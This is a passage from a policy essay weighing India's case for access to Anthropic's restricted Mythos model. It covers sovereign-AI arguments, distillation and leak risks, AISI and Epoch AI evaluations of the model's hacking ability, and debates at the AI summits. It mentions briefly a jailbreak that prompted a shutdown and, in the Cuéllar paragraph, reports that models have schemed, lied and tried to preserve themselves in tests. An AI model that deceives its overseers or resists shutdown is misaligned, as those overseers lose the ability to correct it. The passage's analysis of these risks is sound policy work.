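Others in India think the country should depend less on American technology. Eleven days before Chaudhuri's essay appeared, Gateway House's *India's quest for sovereign AI* (2026) described Mythos itself as a threat. In it, Ashish Bharadwaj argues that a foreign company able to find flaws in all major software holds a "master key", which leaves India's banks and infrastructure dependent on that company's goodwill for their security. He wants India to combine foreign innovation with local control, and says it already offers its digital public infrastructure and low-cost AI models to more than 45 countries.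 A poorer country may find that offer more attractive than anything in the corridor. But Bharadwaj does not explain how India would get a model that matches Mythos.

The June shutdown strengthened this camp. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, reports proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year and calls to adopt open-source models. Kumar, in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, reports that the government began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure.

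Kapoor and Zutshi point to India's nuclear programme, which the country built over decades while other countries denied it technology. Chaudhuri uses the 2008 nuclear agreement to show that India can negotiate access. The two readings are compatible, since India may have got better terms because it had already built so much itself.

Bhandari makes a more practical case for building. India's national AI programme has a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees), nearly half of it set aside for compute, and has exceeded its original GPU target. But it bought those chips abroad, at prices and under export rules India does not control. Bhandari compares cheap public access to them to subsidising buses on an expensive toll road.

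He would rather India make something the leading AI countries need. His example is advanced packaging, which places memory and processors very close together so data moves between them faster. Some parts require only 65-nanometre manufacturing, a much older technology than that used for the best AI chips, and most American export controls do not cover this stage of production. His model is ASML, a Dutch company that was a distant third in its market in the 1990s and is now the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

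Bhandari's plan would give India a stronger bargaining position, not a frontier model. Chaudhuri wants the same thing, but he relies on India's customers rather than its factories. A country that makes an essential part is harder to ignore than one that buys the finished product. But the plan could take a long time, since ASML formed its research consortium in 1998 and took about two decades to get the machines into mass production.

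Chaudhuri does not oppose building Indian models, but he argues that they are not yet real alternatives to American ones and that Indian companies and agencies have to defend their systems in the meantime. After the shutdown, Abhay Karandikar, a member of the government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, told PTI that India had to become self-reliant but conceded that it was lagging in AI infrastructure and hardware.

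Bhandari also suggests things India could build that would improve its access much sooner. He thinks India might have received Mythos earlier if it had already had safety institutes, ways of testing models and secure systems for companies to run them on. Chaudhuri's corridor would need the same things, because American officials are unlikely to accept assurances India can't verify.

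## Does he think wider access conflicts with preventing catastrophic harm?

Chaudhuri accepts that powerful AI can be dangerous in the wrong hands, but he seems to think governments can deal with this by choosing recipients they trust, including India. He is not known to have discussed catastrophic risk at length. The best guide to his view is four short statements from 2024 to 2026, each in a text mainly about something else.

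### The four statements

In September 2024 Chaudhuri wrote that an Indian AI institute could meet the safety needs in the Bletchley Declaration and stay "clear of the shadow of domestic regulations". He treated safety as technical work for a laboratory and did not say which dangers worried him most.

In April 2025 Chaudhuri and Mohanty wrote that the rationale for the Diffusion Rule "remains sound", though they wanted its caps revised. The rule was meant to stop chip smuggling and the movement of AI training infrastructure to adversarial countries. The paper also reports calls to exempt open-weight models from export controls. These are hard to reconcile with the rule's aims, because officials can refuse to license a shipment of chips but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The paper does not discuss what to do about an open-weight model with dangerous abilities.

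In December 2025 Chaudhuri told ANI that discussions in countries like the United States and China often revolve around superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He said India focuses on what AI can do today for farmers, patients and students. He was mostly describing government policy, and he did not say that superintelligence was impossible or harmless. He also called regulation "obviously important", but described the government as preferring to wait. If it waits, AI may gain a dangerous ability before there are rules for it, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than four months after he spoke.

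By May 2026 Chaudhuri saw a model's dangerous abilities as a reason for India to get access to it quickly. He described the American companies' caution as responsible and named distillation by countries like China and Russia as the "key concern". He also accepted that India might have to adjust its regulations to satisfy Washington. This was a change from 2024, when he wanted India to work on safety without new regulation, though the new rules would be meant to secure access.

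In the later texts, he still sees the danger as hostile states getting hold of American technology. He does not discuss AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, and apart from distillation he says little about how India's own access might add to the risk. Mythos did not change his priorities for long. In December 2026 he again contrasted countries that build the best models with India, which would put them to use. "What is the point of the engine if you don't have the roads?" he asked in the interview that Webindia123 carried.

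Some Indian strategists do discuss superintelligence. In the foreword to *India's AI Gambit*, published by the Indian think tank NatStrat, its head, Pankaj Saran, cites a petition to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. He adds that India "can legitimately demand responsible behaviour from AI leaders". But Chaudhuri's emphasis is common. In CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), analysts said that wider adoption and its consequences were a more immediate concern for India than existential risk.

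### An Indian bank and a restricted model

Suppose an Indian bank runs widely used software as well as code its own engineers wrote years ago. An American company has a restricted model that can find flaws in both. With early access, the bank's engineers can search their code, check which flaws are real and repair them before attackers have a comparable tool.

Without access, the bank still benefits when the makers of its software use the model and release fixes. But nobody abroad is likely to check the bank's own code. In *The Making of a Mythos*, an issue brief for the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA published two days after Chaudhuri's essay, Pradhan (2026) worries about old systems. She wants India to update or replace them, which takes engineers and money as well as a model.

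Giving the bank access creates risks for everyone else. A criminal could steal an employee's login, or an employee could use the model to attack another bank. Someone could also use the account for distillation, by sending the model a very large number of requests, recording the answers and training another model on them. The copy would probably be weaker than the original, but its owner could run it anywhere, without the original company's safeguards.

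These risks grow with the number of recipients. If each recipient had an independent 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33% with 40 recipients and 63% with 100. The 1% is invented, but the total risk rises in the same way for any similar figure. The bank gets most of the benefit of its own access, while a leak could hurt people in any country, so the bank will tend to want access even when the world would be safer if it waited.

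The usual compromise is to give a dangerous tool to selected defenders first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) calls this "differential access" and applies the term to Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Chaudhuri's corridor would extend the arrangement to India.

The corridor's assurances would work only if they showed who was using the model and limited the bank to testing its own systems. Somebody would have to watch for distillation, which is difficult because a single request from a distiller can look just like an engineer's. The company would need to be able to cut off one bad user quickly without cutting off the whole country, and India would have to investigate misuse.

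Chaudhuri specifies none of this. His precedents help only a little, because an inspector can check that a jet engine is still where it should be, but someone can copy a model's abilities through distillation and leave the original untouched. Close monitoring would also reveal weaknesses in an Indian bank's software to an American company.

The June shutdown shows how much disruption one failure can cause. *Mythos Blocked* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that it was triggered by a claimed jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Vetting Indian users through a corridor would not by itself protect them from a jailbreak discovered elsewhere.

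### How much do defenders lose without access?

The British government's AI Security Institute found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) that Mythos Preview was a real advance in hacking ability. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that require breaking into a system and retrieving hidden text. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

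The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and estimated that people would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos captured the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before.

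The simulations were easier than many real targets because they had no active defenders and did not penalise Mythos for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them. It advised organisations to install updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep good logs, all of which an Indian bank can do without Mythos.

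For the bank, it matters whether Mythos is better at finding flaws or at exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, treats the two abilities separately. Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at exploiting known flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI examined, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so heavier spending may explain some of the rise. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. When the developers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried Mythos, it found one minor flaw. Epoch AI thinks the model's main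 advantages in finding flaws are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which ones matter.

This weakens Chaudhuri's case for urgency. A bank without Mythos could probably find many of its flaws using models already on sale, though its engineers would waste more time on false alarms. Mythos's clearest lead is in writing exploits, which help defenders confirm that a flaw is real but are more valuable to attackers. A leak could therefore do more harm than making one bank wait a few months. The case for early access is stronger for a national agency such as CERT-In, because it can help many organisations while adding only one recipient.

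On the other hand, a seven-month lead is short. If other developers kept to the trend, models as good at exploits as Mythos would arrive around November 2026, about when CERT-In got access to it. If defenders have to wait until a model is safe to share, attackers may already have something similar.

Balaraman Ravindran, a professor of AI at IIT Madras, shares Chaudhuri's sense of urgency but not his focus on restricted models. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran 2026), he says defenders who move quickly can use the same tools as attackers to repair their software before it is attacked. He wants India to start with the models it can already use. He also worries that some open-weight models seem to have significant hacking abilities, which would make restrictions on Mythos less useful.

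Access may not help defenders much if they cannot afford to use the model. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) relays Drew Breunig's argument that defenders will have to spend more on finding exploits than attackers spend on using them. The British results give this some support, because Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. Attackers could still outspend a small bank in a poor country that had the same model.

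No commentator appears to have answered Chaudhuri by name. The closest to a reply is a debate in India over whether to seek access to Mythos at all. A month before his essay, ThePrint's *AI model Claude Mythos has alarmed the US* (2026) urged the government to act at once. In *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, an Indian critic argues that pleading for American technology gives up digital sovereignty and will not help the country's defences. The critic prefers open-source tools that Indians can run and change themselves. Epoch AI's findings partly support that preference for finding flaws, but much less for exploiting them.

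### Did the summits abandon safety?

India presented the New Delhi summit much as Chaudhuri had described its policy in December 2025, putting practical benefits first. Critics saw this as a retreat from the safety work that began at Bletchley. Shortly before the summit, Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026) said that Emmanuel Macron had dropped the focus on safety at the Paris summit and that New Delhi was unlikely to restore it.

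Ravindran, who led the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan, thinks the summit broadened the idea of safety instead of abandoning it. He says that more than 60% of its events and discussions dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". That is weak evidence about frontier risk, since the figure would include a session on cheap chips. He also considers job losses a safety issue and worries about people becoming emotionally dependent on AI.

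His main example is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of benchmarks, testing methods and advice for countries with few resources. He says Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA supported the idea, but governments did not commit enough money for the Commons to develop tools of its own. In June 2026 it was still being set up. The working group also wrote a guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed. The note lists issues that a national policy should address but does not prescribe how. Ravindran thinks almost none of those countries would have backed a stricter text.

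These are useful for a country that wants to test a health or farming system in its own languages, but they do much less about models that can carry out cyberattacks.

Much of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. Ravindran says it would have been wrong to open a summit in the Global South by warning of "a 0.0001 percent existential risk". He gives no basis for the figure, which was probably rhetorical. Putting health care first is easy to defend if the risk is that small, but someone who thinks it is several per cent would want a very different summit.

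Frontier AI became harder to ignore less than two months after the summit, when Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit flaws on its own. Ravindran concedes that people were not expecting this. It was less of a surprise to the AI Security Institute, which had tracked AI models' hacking abilities since 2023 and seen them improve quickly. This is a good argument for having testers, which Chaudhuri's 2024 proposal did not include.

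Tejas Bharadwaj of Carnegie India views the change favourably. In his essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues, he writes that talk of existential threats "gradually matured" into work on making AI secure and trustworthy. But he thinks governments now need to negotiate and test an international mechanism to deal with the risks. He suggests that Switzerland, the next host, start talks on an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, to audit AI models independently and give developing countries access to testing tools. This would let those countries learn what a dangerous model can do without each having to run it. Bharadwaj sees little interest in a global watchdog among the leading AI countries, and at New Delhi the United States objected strongly to global governance of AI.

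Cuéllar, who attended all four summits, puts himself in the middle. In *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar 2026), he calls the turn towards benefits "predictable and reasonable". He argues that countries that see nothing to gain from AI will not join a serious conversation about its risks. But he thinks people do not take loss of control seriously enough, and points to models that have schemed, lied and tried to preserve themselves in controlled tests. He does not want development to slow down. His position comes closest to combining Chaudhuri's priorities with the concerns of the Bletchley summit, but it includes loss of control, a danger that Chaudhuri leaves out.

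None of these defenders is fully independent. Ravindran is judging his own group's work, and Carnegie India was a knowledge partner to another of the summit's working groups.

Trisha Ray, writing for the Atlantic Council (2025) before the summit, objected to making safety one of seven themes because she thinks all the others depend on it. Her example is an AI system that advises small farmers. If its developers train it to be right on average, it may fail in extreme weather, and a confident wrong forecast can do more harm than a tentative right one. The farmers Chaudhuri mentioned in his December interview also need safety work, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

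### Does including more countries make AI safer?

Some advocates go further than Cuéllar and argue that including the Global South in itself makes AI safer. Podar, Baffour and colleagues, writing for the youth advocacy network Encode in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, warn that companies could move risky activities to countries with weak rules, as rich countries shipped toxic waste to poorer ones until the Basel Convention restricted the trade. They also expect governments to resist agreements they had no part in writing. And developing countries may notice dangers that others miss, such as the new kinds of fraud that came with mobile banking in Africa.

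These are good reasons to include developing countries in making the rules, but they do not show that more countries should have the most dangerous models. Podar and colleagues compare weak regulation to a leaky bucket, where one hole compromises the entire bucket. The same comparison could justify keeping a model like Mythos away from any country that cannot protect it. Podar and colleagues would respond by helping to set up AI safety institutes across the Global South, which would also help those countries offer credible assurances.

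The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) addresses the conflict more directly. It recommends open-weight models, shared datasets and licences that make proprietary models easier to use, with safeguards so that openness does not spread the risks. It also calls for developing countries to lead a review of the benefits and harms of AI systems already in use.

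One of its precedents is global health, where patent pools and cheaper licences brought medicines to poorer countries. That approach works well for a farming adviser or a translation model, because extra copies mostly help more people, but less well for a model that can break into computer networks, because attackers can use copies too. Most of what Chaudhuri wants for farmers, patients and students is the safer kind of AI, which countries could share widely without deciding who should have Mythos.
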